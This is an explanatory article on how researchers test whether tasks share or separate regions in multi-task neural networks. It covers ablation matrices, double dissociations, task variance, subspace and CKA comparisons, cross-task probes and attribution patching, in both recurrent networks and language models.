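# Shared activations and ablation effects across tasks in a multi-task network

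## What is a multi-task network, and what would make it modular?

A multi-task network is a single artificial neural network that performs several tasks with one set of weights. The same network might sort photographs by both subject and artistic style, or answer arithmetic questions and translate French. Researchers who study such networks want to know whether each task uses its own parts of the network or all the tasks use the same parts. They mainly investigate this by recording the network's activity during each task and comparing the recordings, or by disabling a part and seeing which tasks fail. If different tasks depend on different parts, the network is modular in one sense, but it may not be modular in other senses of the word.

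The smallest part is the unit, a single artificial neuron. For each input a unit outputs one number, its activation. To get that number, the unit multiplies each incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers. After that the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next. In a recurrent network the units also feed back into one another, so each has a new activation at every time step. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and it can matter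 to a task even when no single unit does.

### Heads, rules and prompts

A network that uses one set of weights for all its tasks needs some way to select the current task. One arrangement puts a separate output layer, or head, for each task on top of a shared trunk of earlier layers. A photograph goes through the trunk once, then the subject head classifies its subject and the style head classifies its style. Each head is specific to its task by construction, so disabling the style head ends style classification without affecting the other tasks. The more interesting question is whether parts of the trunk are also specific to particular tasks.

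Networks with a rule input also share their output units. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a typical case, a recurrent network that performs twenty tasks taken from research on animal and human cognition. The rule input is a list of numbers, all zero except one, whose position indicates the task. It stays on for the whole trial. A fixation input is also on from the start, and the network must keep a fixation output active while that input is on. When the fixation input goes off, the network must report a direction (left or right in this version) through a ring of output units. A trial counts as correct only if the network held fixation and reported the correct direction.

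The twenty tasks fall into five families: Go, Anti, Decision Making, Delayed Decision Making and Matching. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use eleven similar tasks and compare two of them closely. In the Anti task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a single stimulus. In the decision task, it must report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. A stimulus on the left requires the response "left" in a simple Go task and "right" in an Anti task, and only the rule input differs. The only parts of the network designed to be specific to a task are the weights leading out of its rule input, so any separation of the tasks among the recurrent units results from training.

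A large language model gets its task from the prompt, the text that a user supplies. It has no fixed list of tasks, so the researcher decides what counts as one. The prompt also contains the instruction and the material it applies to. Activations on an arithmetic prompt and a translation prompt may therefore differ only because the words differ, even if the model uses the same mechanisms for both tasks.

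Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to that vector, usually in two steps. First, attention heads (unrelated to the output heads above) move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's stream. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately, passing its vector through a wide layer of units, usually called neurons, and adding the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. An attention head or a whole MLP block counts as one component. Because each component only adds to the stream, an experimenter can remove one component's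 contribution and let everything else run.

### Disabling a region

A region is any part of a network that an experimenter chooses to disable, such as a group of units, a set of weights, a component, or a direction in activation space. It need not match a natural part of the network, so a random tenth of the units also counts. Ablation means disabling a region and measuring the effect. The simplest way to disable a region is to set its activations to zero while the network runs. Neuroscientists call the equivalent damage in a brain a lesion.

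The loss for a region and task is the intact network's score on that task minus its score with the region ablated. An ablation matrix lists these losses, with a row for each region and a column for each task. Suppose a network scores 95% on both an Anti task and a decision task. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and a loss of about 45 points means the network can no longer do the task.

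| Region ablated | Loss on Anti | Loss on decision |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 43 | 2 |
| Region 2 | 40 | 38 |

Without region 2, the network performs close to chance on both tasks, so region 2 is shared in the sense that both tasks depend on it. Ablating region 1 impairs Anti but spares the other task, a pattern called a single dissociation. This doesn't establish that region 1 is specific to Anti. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, warns that a single dissociation may arise because one task is easier than the other. If Anti is the more fragile task, damage almost anywhere might impair it first.

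Suppose instead that region 2 had come out like this:

| Region ablated | Loss on Anti | Loss on decision |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 43 | 2 |
| Region 2 | 1 | 38 |

Now there is a double dissociation: ablating region 1 impairs Anti and spares the decision task, and ablating region 2 does the reverse. The fragility of Anti cannot explain both rows, because Anti is the task that survives in the second. (Whether the pattern proves that the network is modular is a harder question.)

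Real networks tend to be less cleanly divided. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports subnetworks that kept more of their accuracy on their own tasks than on the others, but also contained structure common to several tasks. A partly shared region would have intermediate values across its row of the matrix.

Small entries in an ablation matrix should be checked as carefully as large ones. A loss of 2 points could be nothing, or it could be a real effect that the test was too noisy to measure precisely. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, complains that researchers seldom appreciate that a nonsignificant result is poor evidence that a manipulation had no effect. In one of his examples from human brain recordings, an apparently negligible effect of 2.5 milliseconds had an error margin wide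 enough to allow a true effect of 15. He asks researchers to report a confidence interval and to decide how small an effect must be to treat it as zero. For an ablation matrix, this means defining how small a loss must be for a task to count as "spared".

### Where the double dissociation came from

The logic predates these networks. Caplan (2018), in *Double Dissociation*, credits the term to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who argued in 1955 that double dissociations were "needed for conclusive proof" that a function has a particular location in the brain. Simplified textbook examples are speaking versus understanding speech (damage to Broca's area versus Wernicke's area) and memory for words versus images (left versus right temporal lobe).

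Teuber had come to the problem through war injuries. According to Hurvich, Jameson and Rosenblith (1987), in *Hans-Lukas Teuber*, he began studying men with acute battle injuries at the San Diego Naval Hospital in the 1940s. At New York University he then recruited veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds, choosing them for their wounds rather than their complaints. He compared them with veterans who had peripheral nerve wounds. The brain-injured group eventually grew to 520 patients. The double dissociation was his answer to the practical difficulty of knowing where a lesion was and what it had caused. To attribute a deficit to a lesion, one should also find a lesion elsewhere that produces a different deficit and leaves the original ability intact.

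The method suits artificial networks better than patients. Damasceno notes that natural lesions are never exactly alike, varying in size and distribution from patient to patient. In the clinic, the two halves of a double dissociation usually come from different patients. An experimenter with a trained network can ablate region 1, restore it exactly, and then ablate region 2 in the same network, as many times as necessary.

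An ablation matrix still has the limitation that its columns are whole tasks, while a module may do only part of one. Sternberg distinguishes dissociating tasks from dissociating the subprocesses within a task, and gives an experiment by Merabet and colleagues as an example. Volunteers felt patterns of raised dots and judged either their roughness or the distance between them. Magnetic stimulation of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, disturbed the roughness judgements but hardly affected the distance judgements. Stimulation of the occipital cortex, normally associated with vision, did the opposite.

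That is a clean double dissociation of two tasks. It shows that something in the roughness task depends on one region and something in the distance task depends on another. Each task involves moving the fingers, forming an impression of the surface, extracting the relevant quantity and turning it into a number, and the two tasks might differ at any of these steps. We can only identify the step responsible by assuming a theory of both tasks, and the experiment does not test that theory.

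### Wiring and function

Modularity can also be a property of the wiring alone. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish structural from functional modularity. Structural modularity is the degree to which the connections form dense groups with few links between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which different tasks or computations depend on separable regions, regardless of the wiring.

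The usual measure of structural modularity is a number called *Q*. It is the fraction of connections that run inside groups, minus the fraction one would expect there if the same connections were shuffled at random, with each unit keeping as many as it had. Suppose there are two groups of *n* units. Every possible connection exists inside each group, and a fraction *p* of the possible connections exists between them in each direction. That makes 2*n*² connections inside the groups and 2*pn*² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + *p*). Random shuffling would put half of them inside. Subtracting gives the formula that Béna and Goodman use:

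*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

When every cross-connection exists, *p* is 1 and *Q* is 0. *Q* rises to about 0.41 when only one in ten exists, and to 1/2, the maximum for two equal groups, when none do.

Computing *Q* doesn't require running the network, which is convenient but also a weakness, because *Q* depends only on which units are connected and not on what passes along the connections. Béna and Goodman found that networks with quite high *Q* could still have poorly specialised modules, and they cite other work in which functional specialisation appeared without modular wiring. Evidence for functional modularity therefore has to come from running the network.

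### What to ask of a functional module

Most lists of criteria go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *The Modularity of Mind* appeared in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine features, which include fast processing, automatic operation and a characteristic course of development. Fodor did not require all nine. A system counted as modular if it had most of them to an interesting degree, though he gave some more weight than others. Several are about minds and have little bearing on a trained network. Béna and Goodman, drawing on a later refinement of Fodor's account, work with four properties:

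- **Sub-function:** the module does only a part of some more complex overall job.
- **Domain specificity:** it responds to and operates on only certain types of input.
- **Separate modifiability:** damage to one module does not affect how another works.
- **Information encapsulation:** it has restricted access to information outside its own state.

Activations are most directly relevant to domain specificity. If a group of units is active during Anti trials and nearly silent during decision trials, that is evidence of a restricted domain. Saha and colleagues point out that researchers often stop there and treat the selectivity of individual units as a proxy for modularity. This can mislead in two ways. A region may be active during a task even though the network could do the task just as well without it. Two independent computations may also each be spread over every unit, along different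 directions in activation space, so that no single unit looks selective.

Ablation is the test for separate modifiability, and recordings cannot replace it, because the property concerns what happens when part of the network is damaged. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, that filming a car's speedometer will tell you how fast the car is going but very little about what makes it move. Ablation is limited too, since a large drop in performance shows that the task needed the region but not what the region contributed.

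To test for sub-function, researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to predict an intermediate result from a region's activations. For example, if a task requires recognising two handwritten digits and a probe can recover one digit from a region but does badly on the other, the region seems to perform one part of the task. The probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers also need an ablation to test whether the rest of the network uses it. They have to measure the ablation's effect on each part of the task, for the reason shown by the dot-pattern experiment.

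Encapsulation is the hardest of the four to test and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the one Fodor treated as more or less essential. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The viewer's knowledge does not reach whatever produces the appearance. Ablating a region reveals little about what information could reach it while it was working. Activations can count against encapsulation if a probe finds another module's information inside the region, but a probe that finds none may just be too weak. A more direct test would vary the activity elsewhere in the network, hold the region's proper input fixed, and check whether the region's activations change. A transformer's architecture does not enforce encapsulation, because every component can read what any component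 in an earlier layer has added to the residual stream. If a region of a language model is encapsulated, it is because its learned weights filter out most of what it could read.

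## How can activations show that two tasks share a representation?

Activations are the easiest evidence about sharing to collect, because a researcher only has to run the network and record them. Researchers also use them to choose which regions to ablate. A representation here is the pattern of activations that distinguishes one input from another, such as a stimulus on the left from one on the right. Two tasks might share a representation by using the same units or the same directions in activation space. They might also use different units but arrange the same inputs in the same way relative to each other. No single measure detects all of these forms of sharing, and two measures can give conflicting results on the same network.

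### Task variance

Researchers can test whether a unit carries information during a task by varying the stimulus and checking whether the unit's activation changes. The task variance of a unit in task A, written TV_A, is the variance of its activation across that task's stimuli, usually averaged over the time steps of a trial. Researchers often turn off the network's internal noise first, so that only the stimuli cause variation.

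Fractional task variance (FTV) compares two tasks in one unit:

FTV = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B)

The FTV runs from −1 to 1. A unit with a variance of 0.9 in the Anti task and 0.1 in the decision task has an FTV of (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, so its activity varies across stimuli mostly during Anti. A unit with a variance of 0.5 in both tasks has an FTV of 0. In a histogram of FTV over all the units, peaks near −1 and 1 suggest that the tasks engage different units, and a single peak at 0 suggests that they engage the same ones.

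The peak at 0 can include nearly silent units as well as units that are active in both tasks. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), a comparison of humans and AI models on working-memory tasks, gives the usual reading, that a unit with an FTV of 0 "stays equally active during both tasks". But a unit with a variance of only 0.001 in each task also scores 0, and a network with many such units would produce a large central peak and look as if its tasks shared most of their units. A nearly silent unit can also look like a specialist, since variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 give an FTV of 0.8.

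Researchers often divide each unit's variances by its largest one before clustering. This makes quiet units look like active ones, because variances of 0.001 and 0.001 become 1 and 1, just as 0.5 and 0.5 do. Dropping the quiet units first avoids this. Any threshold for doing so is somewhat arbitrary, but using one is better than using none. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) excluded units whose variances summed to less than 0.01 over all tasks, and also excluded tasks on which the network scored below 90%.

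Task variance also misses activity that stays constant within a task. A unit that responds only to the rule input might output 5 throughout every Anti trial and 0 throughout every decision trial. Its variance across stimuli is 0 in both tasks, even though it could switch the network from one task to the other. Task variance also doesn't show what a unit represents. A unit with equal variances in two tasks might vary with the stimulus direction in one and the strength of the evidence in the other.

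### From variances to candidate regions

With more than two tasks, each unit has a list of variances, one per task, and researchers can group units with similar lists. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, grouped units this way in recurrent networks of 256 units that choose between goods. In most of the networks' five tasks, the goods appear together, but the sequential task shows one good after the other, so the network has to remember the first. The ternary task offers three goods instead of two options.

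They divided each unit's variances by the largest of them, which gave a profile of five numbers, and grouped the profiles with *k*-means, an algorithm that sorts points into *k* groups around *k* centres. They chose the *k* with the highest average silhouette score. A unit's silhouette score is its average distance to the nearest other group minus its average distance to its own group, divided by the larger of the two distances. For example, a unit with an average distance of 0.2 to its own group and 0.8 to the nearest other group scores (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75.

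In a representative network, the excitatory units (those with only positive outgoing weights) fell into three clusters and the inhibitory units into two. Across all the networks, there was a cluster of units whose activity varied in every task, and there were others whose activity varied mainly in one or two, such as the ternary or the sequential task.

Each cluster is only a candidate region for ablation, because a clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not the units really form groups. Battista and colleagues searched from *k* = 2 to *k* = 20, so their search could not have returned a single undivided population. The score for the chosen *k* therefore has to be high in itself, not just higher than the scores for other values of *k*.

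Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, refined the measure by computing variances separately for each period of a trial, such as stimulus, memory and response. This separated units that whole-task variances would have grouped together. One group varied during the response period of tasks in which the network answers from memory, and a different group varied when it had to react immediately to a new stimulus. They clustered the units hierarchically and acknowledge that the choice of where to cut the resulting tree into clusters is arbitrary. For some ablations, they merged neighbouring clusters.

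### Overlap among the top units

Another approach ranks the units separately for each task and asks how many appear near the top of both lists. The ranking can use mean activation, task variance, or an estimate of causal effect such as attribution patching. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of top units, the Jaccard index is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

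A *J* of 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap, but values in between have to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of *k* units out of *N* share *k*²/*N* units on average. In a layer of 1,000 units, two random sets of 100 share about 10, so *J* is about 10/190, or 0.05. If the top 100 units for each task share 40, *J* is 40/160, or 0.25, nearly five times the chance level. If each set instead contains the top 500 units, random sets would share about 250 and *J* would be about 0.33, so a *J* of 0.33 at that size is weaker evidence of a shared representation than 0.25 with sets of 100.

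The overlap between random sets is easy to exceed, because some units may be highly active on almost any input and so appear in every task's top list. A better baseline is the overlap with a third task that has no obvious connection to the other two. It also helps to split one task's trials in half and compare the rankings from each half, because a ranking that varies within a task can't be expected to match another task's. Another weakness of the index is that it fully counts the unit ranked 100th and ignores the one ranked 101st, however small the difference between them.

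### Comparing directions

Measures based on single units can indicate sharing where there is none. Let *s* be −1 for a stimulus on the left and 1 for one on the right. In task A, units 1 and 2 both output *s*. In task B, unit 1 outputs *s* and unit 2 outputs −*s*. Each unit has the same variance in both tasks, so both have an FTV of 0 and the Jaccard index is 1. But activity lies along the direction (1, 1) in task A and (1, −1) in task B. These directions are perpendicular, so a later part of the network could read either signal without interference from the other.

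To detect this, researchers compare subspaces. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a task's activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Let *V_A* be a matrix whose columns are the first *k* of these components for task A, each of length 1, and let *C_B* be the covariance matrix of the activations in task B. The share of task B's variance that task A's components explain is

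tr(*V_A*ᵀ *C_B* *V_A*) / tr(*C_B*)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the two-unit example the share is 0. Driscoll and colleagues set it beside the share that the task's own components explain, which is the most that *k* directions could achieve. Two of their tasks required the network to judge whether successive stimuli fell on the same side of a boundary, and to respond if they did (in one task) or if they didn't (in the other). During the stimulus period the components of one task explained the other's activity well. For a pair with less in common, a delayed response away from the stimulus and an immediate response towards it, they explained little.

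The comparison is asymmetric. If task B uses one of the five directions that task A uses, A's components explain all of B's variance, but B's single component explains only part of A's. The chance level is *k*/*D*, the average fraction of variance explained by *k* random directions among *D* units, or about 8% for 10 directions among 128 units.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of *V_A*ᵀ*V_B*. The subspaces share a direction if an angle is 0° and are perpendicular if all the angles are 90°. Battista and colleagues found small angles among four of their tasks, while the sequential task occupied a nearly perpendicular subspace.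 They measured this after the rule cue but before the network received any goods as input, so the angles describe how the network prepared for each task, not how it compared the offers.

Principal angles don't reflect how much activity lies along each direction, so a direction with little activity counts as much as a dominant one. They also depend on the number of directions in each subspace. For example, two planes in a three-dimensional space always meet in a line, so their smallest angle is 0° whatever the tasks are. Battista and colleagues chose the number of directions using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the components. The ratio equals 2 if two components have equal variance and the rest have none, and it falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates in one component.

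### Comparing geometry

Two tasks could use the same subspace but arrange their inputs differently within it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from cognitive neuroscience, compares the arrangements. The researcher presents the same inputs in both tasks and, within each task, computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. Each task's distances form a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix, and the correlation between the two tables is the similarity score. For example, the score is high if, in both tasks, left and right are far apart and up lies halfway between them.

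Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. Let *X* hold the activations in task A, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let *Y* hold the activations in task B for the same inputs in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains it, the score is high when pairs of inputs with a high inner product in one representation also have one in the other. It runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that it stays the same if one rotates either representation or multiplies it by a constant.

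CKA and RSA scores don't depend on which units carry a pattern. This is useful for comparing different networks, whose units don't correspond, but it is a serious limitation when testing whether two tasks share parts of one network. If task A uses units 1 to 50 and task B produces an exact copy of the same pattern in units 51 to 100, both scores are 1. A high CKA between two tasks means that the network arranges the inputs similarly in both, but it isn't evidence that both tasks use the same region.

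CKA has well-documented faults even as a measure of arrangement. The most basic is a bias towards high scores when there are few inputs. For two sets of independent random activations with *N* units and *M* inputs, CKA is roughly *N*/(*N* + *M*). With 256 units, that is about 0.72 for 100 inputs and 0.02 for 10,000. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that CKA depends on the ratio of features to samples and can be high when there is no real similarity.

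Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, trace the bias to self-comparisons, which always look similar. The calculation averages over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself, and some of its terms also pair each unit with itself. A widely used correction leaves out the self-paired inputs, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) extends it to cases where researchers have recorded only a sample of the units. This extension matters more for brains than for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit in a layer. These corrections reduce the bias, but Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be entirely free of it.

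Noise can also lower the CKA score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit on CKA for two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong, irrelevant noise spread over many dimensions. The limit is roughly √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and *P* is the number of data points. With 2 dimensions and 800 data points, it is 0.05, so two tasks could share a signal completely and still have a CKA near zero.

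*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA and RSA in their raw forms are sensitive to the scaling of individual features and to duplicated features. If one unit's activations become ten times larger, its contribution to the inner products becomes a hundred times larger, although the information is the same. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared the two measures on the same brain recordings from people viewing scenes. Their scores agreed fairly closely across brain regions, with a correlation of 0.91, but CKA gave higher alignment in one high-level visual region and lower alignment in early visual cortex. The paper attributes these differences to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant dimensions.

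Xiong and colleagues analyse an alternative, the centred kernel distance, which takes the squared difference between the two tables of inner products instead of their normalised overlap. It has an unbiased estimator, whose error shrinks with more inputs and units at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. They don't claim that it is the better measure in general. Two details limit its use for comparing tasks. Their analysis assumes that the units in the two systems are independent samples, whereas two tasks in one network involve the same units. Also, the usual error bars, which come from resampling the data, become unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it would be if the two tasks had the same representation.

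### Testing a probe on another task

Cross-task decoding tests whether the network encodes a particular piece of information the same way in both tasks. The researcher trains a probe on activations from task A, for example to predict whether the stimulus was on the left or the right. A linear probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are learned, and predicts "right" if the result is positive. The researcher then tests the same probe, without retraining, on activations from task B.

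The transferred probe's score must be compared with that of a second probe, trained and tested on task B. If the second probe scores 95% and the transferred probe scores 93%, the two tasks represent stimulus side in nearly the same way. If the transferred probe scores 50%, the information is present in both tasks but the code differs. If it scores near 0%, both tasks encode stimulus side along the same direction but with opposite signs.

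Suppose task A is the simple Go task and task B is the Anti task. The stimulus and response always match in Go, so a probe trained to find the stimulus may have learned to find the response instead. Testing the probe on Anti would show which it had learned, because a probe that finds the response would be wrong nearly every time.

If a probe trained on one task also works on another, that is strong evidence that the tasks share a code, though the code may account for only a small part of the activity. Failure is harder to interpret, because a difference in average activation between the tasks will put the probe's cut-off *b* in the wrong place even if its direction *w* is right. Subtracting each task's mean activation first corrects this.

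*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) reports shared codes of this general kind in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The same subspaces of neural activity represented task-relevant information in several tasks, but were engaged differently in each.

All these measures can give conflicting results even with only two units. The table gives the activations of units 1 and 2 in each task, where *s* is again the side of the stimulus. The probe is linear and trained with the usual penalty on large weights.

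| Task A | Task B | FTV of each unit | Jaccard index | Variance of B explained by A | CKA | Probe from A tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*s*, 0) | (0, *s*) | 1, −1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | Chance |
| (*s*, *s*) | (*s*, −*s*) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | Chance |
| (*s*, *s*) | (−*s*, −*s*) | 0, 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | Always wrong |

### Similarity that comes from the inputs and outputs

All the measures can also give high scores because the tasks have similar inputs or outputs. RSA and CKA are especially prone to this because they require the same inputs in both tasks. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes a network that decided whether to plant trees in two gardens. Leaf density determined success in one garden and branch density in the other. With some initial weights, the network learned in the "lazy" regime, in which the hidden layer acts much like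 a random expansion of the inputs. The distances between its activations reproduced the grid of leaf and branch densities in the pictures. In such a network, the activations for the two gardens would presumably agree closely because both reflect the structure of the pictures.

An untrained network is a useful control because it receives the same inputs but has learned nothing. Driscoll and colleagues used each network's table of variances to calculate how similar the task periods were to each other. The pattern of similarities matched more closely between two trained networks than between a trained network and an untrained one, so training had produced at least some of the pattern.

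In language models, the equivalent problem is shared vocabulary. "Add 34 and 57" and "Which is larger, 34 or 57?" contain the same numbers, so units that respond to digits will be active on both. Spelling out the numbers, as in "Add thirty-four and fifty-seven", changes the wording but keeps the task the same. If activations on "Add 34 and 57" are more similar to those on the comparison question than to those on the spelled-out version, the similarity reflects the wording more than the task.

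A common output format can also make activations similar. The Anti and decision tasks share their output units, so the recurrent units that drive the response will vary in both. Two language tasks that require a single-letter answer will likewise both engage whatever produces single letters. Such tasks do share a response stage, but this doesn't show that they reach the answer in the same way. In recurrent networks, it helps to analyze the periods of a trial separately. In a language model, the researcher can change the answer format of one task and measure how much of the similarity remains.

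### Information that nothing reads

Even if all these controls succeed, and a signal has the same code in two tasks for reasons unrelated to wording or format, the network may not use the signal in both. Suppose two units have activations *s* + *m* and *s* − *m*, where *s* is the stimulus and *m* is some other quantity, and the output is their sum. The *m* terms cancel, leaving 2*s*. Both units vary with *m* in every task, and a probe can recover *m* perfectly from the difference between their activations. But if the units feed only into this output, *m* has no effect on the network's behavior.

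Trained networks contain signals that do not affect the output, at least for part of a trial. When Driscoll and colleagues trained a network to remember a stimulus and respond later, it represented the stimulus along directions perpendicular to the output weights, so the signal did not affect the output during the stimulus and memory periods. When the fixation input turned off, the activity rotated into directions that did affect the output. A recording from the memory period alone would not have shown that the network eventually needed the signal.

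Driscoll and colleagues give a reason to treat activity as a rough sign of use. They trained their networks with a penalty on activity, so they argue that a network was likely to benefit from any activation away from zero. This seems reasonable for networks trained that way, although the penalty was small and the argument only shows that a benefit is likely. The argument is weaker for any particular task. A unit might help enough in task A to outweigh the penalty, and remain active in task B only because training never found an easy way to silence it there.

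Battista and colleagues separated the encoding of value from its use more sharply by setting all the recurrent weights of their trained networks to zero. The units still received their inputs, and their activations still contained information about value that a probe could have read. In the task where goods varied in both quantity and probability, the product of the two explained those activations better than their sum did, as one would expect if the input weights alone were approximating the value of each offer. But the networks could no longer choose between the offers, because the connections that compared them were gone.

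## How is a region ablated and the damage to each task measured?

When Battista and colleagues set every recurrent weight to zero, they learned that their networks needed recurrent connections, but not which tasks needed which parts. To find that out, researchers ablate smaller regions one at a time and test all the tasks after each ablation. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a region, using one set of examples.
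2. Disable it while the network runs.
3. Test every task on examples that played no part in the choice.
4. Repeat the tests with a control region disabled instead.
5. Enter the losses as a row of the ablation matrix, restore the network, and start on the next region.

Step 3 requires new examples because any method of choosing a region will pick up some accidents of the examples it used, so testing on those same examples would overstate the region's importance to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits in language models. A circuit is the small set of components or units that a method identifies as causally responsible for a task. They chose each circuit using 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

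Earlier studies used simpler versions of the procedure. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a network that guides a robot in moving a metal loop along a curved wire. They divided one layer into ten arbitrary groups of neurons and zeroed the groups one at a time. Removing a group shifted the robot's movements in one direction whatever the input image, but never completely destroyed the robot's ability to make a particular movement.

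Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the damage separately for each class of input. Their network recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. They removed these units one at a time by setting each unit's incoming weights to zero, then measured the accuracy for each digit. If we treat each digit as a task, each removal gives one row of an ablation matrix.

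| Unit removed | Overall loss (points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 points on 1, 4, 7 and 9, about 30 on 6 and 8, under 10 on the rest |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect on any |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 *rose* by 5.7 points |

Overall accuracy would not have shown that unit 12 mattered for many digits and unit 19 mostly for one. Meyes and colleagues suggest that accuracy on 5 improved after ablation because training had lowered accuracy on a few digits while raising it on many others. Another possibility is that the damaged network answered "5" more often, which would raise its accuracy on real 5s even if it had become no better at recognising them. Distinguishing these explanations requires recording the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

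### Choosing the region

Researchers can search a network of 20 units exhaustively, but a language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so they need a way to choose which ones to ablate. In recurrent networks, they often ablate clusters of units with similar task variances.

Another method, the localizer, comes from brain imaging. Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so a researcher finds them in each volunteer, for example by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of nonsense words. In a network, the researcher records every unit's activation on both kinds of text and selects the units whose activations differ most. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report that AlKhamissi and others used a localizer in 2025 to find language units. Ablations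 confirmed that language tasks needed those units, but the results for reasoning were mixed.

The units a localizer selects depend on the contrast it uses. For example, sentences differ from nonsense words in grammar, meaning and familiarity, and units selected with this contrast might be responding to any of these. A localizer also selects units by their activity alone, so it can pick units that carry information the rest of the network doesn't use.

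Attribution patching estimates how much each unit affects the output, for all units together. It is a faster approximation of activation patching, in which the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one unit's activation with its value on another input that has a different right answer, and measures how much the output changes. Activation patching requires a separate run for every unit.

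Let *M*(*a*) be a score for the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, when the unit's activation is *a*. Swapping in the alternative activation lowers the score by *M*(*a*_original) − *M*(*a*_alternative). If *M* were a straight line, that difference would equal the distance between the two activations times the slope. The slope at a point is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every unit. This leads to the formula:

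attribution score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

Han and colleagues illustrate the score with "The keys on the table", which needs the verb "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". If a unit outputs 3 for the first and 1 for the second, and the gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A unit that distinguishes "keys" from "key" without affecting the verb has a gradient near zero, so its score is near zero too. For each task, they summed the scores over all the examples and took the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

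The formula gives a score of zero to any unit with the same activation on both inputs, even if the task depends on that unit. For example, a unit that is active whenever the prompt is an addition problem might output 3 on both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Its score would be (3 − 3) × gradient = 0, even if the model could not add without it. Exact activation patching would miss the unit too, because replacing a 3 with a 3 changes nothing. The problem therefore comes from the choice of inputs, not from the straight-line approximation.

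Exact ties are rare among ordinary neurons, but near-ties have almost the same effect. Exact ties are common among sparse features, which are learned directions in activation space, only a few of which are active at a time. Li and Subramani scored 425,984 such features in one model, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 per example differed between the two inputs and could receive a nonzero score.

Paired inputs usually have the same format, instructions and kind of problem, so units that handle those things will score near zero on every task. If several tasks share such units, the lists of top units will omit them, and the network will look more modular than it is. The lists can also omit units that only one task needs.

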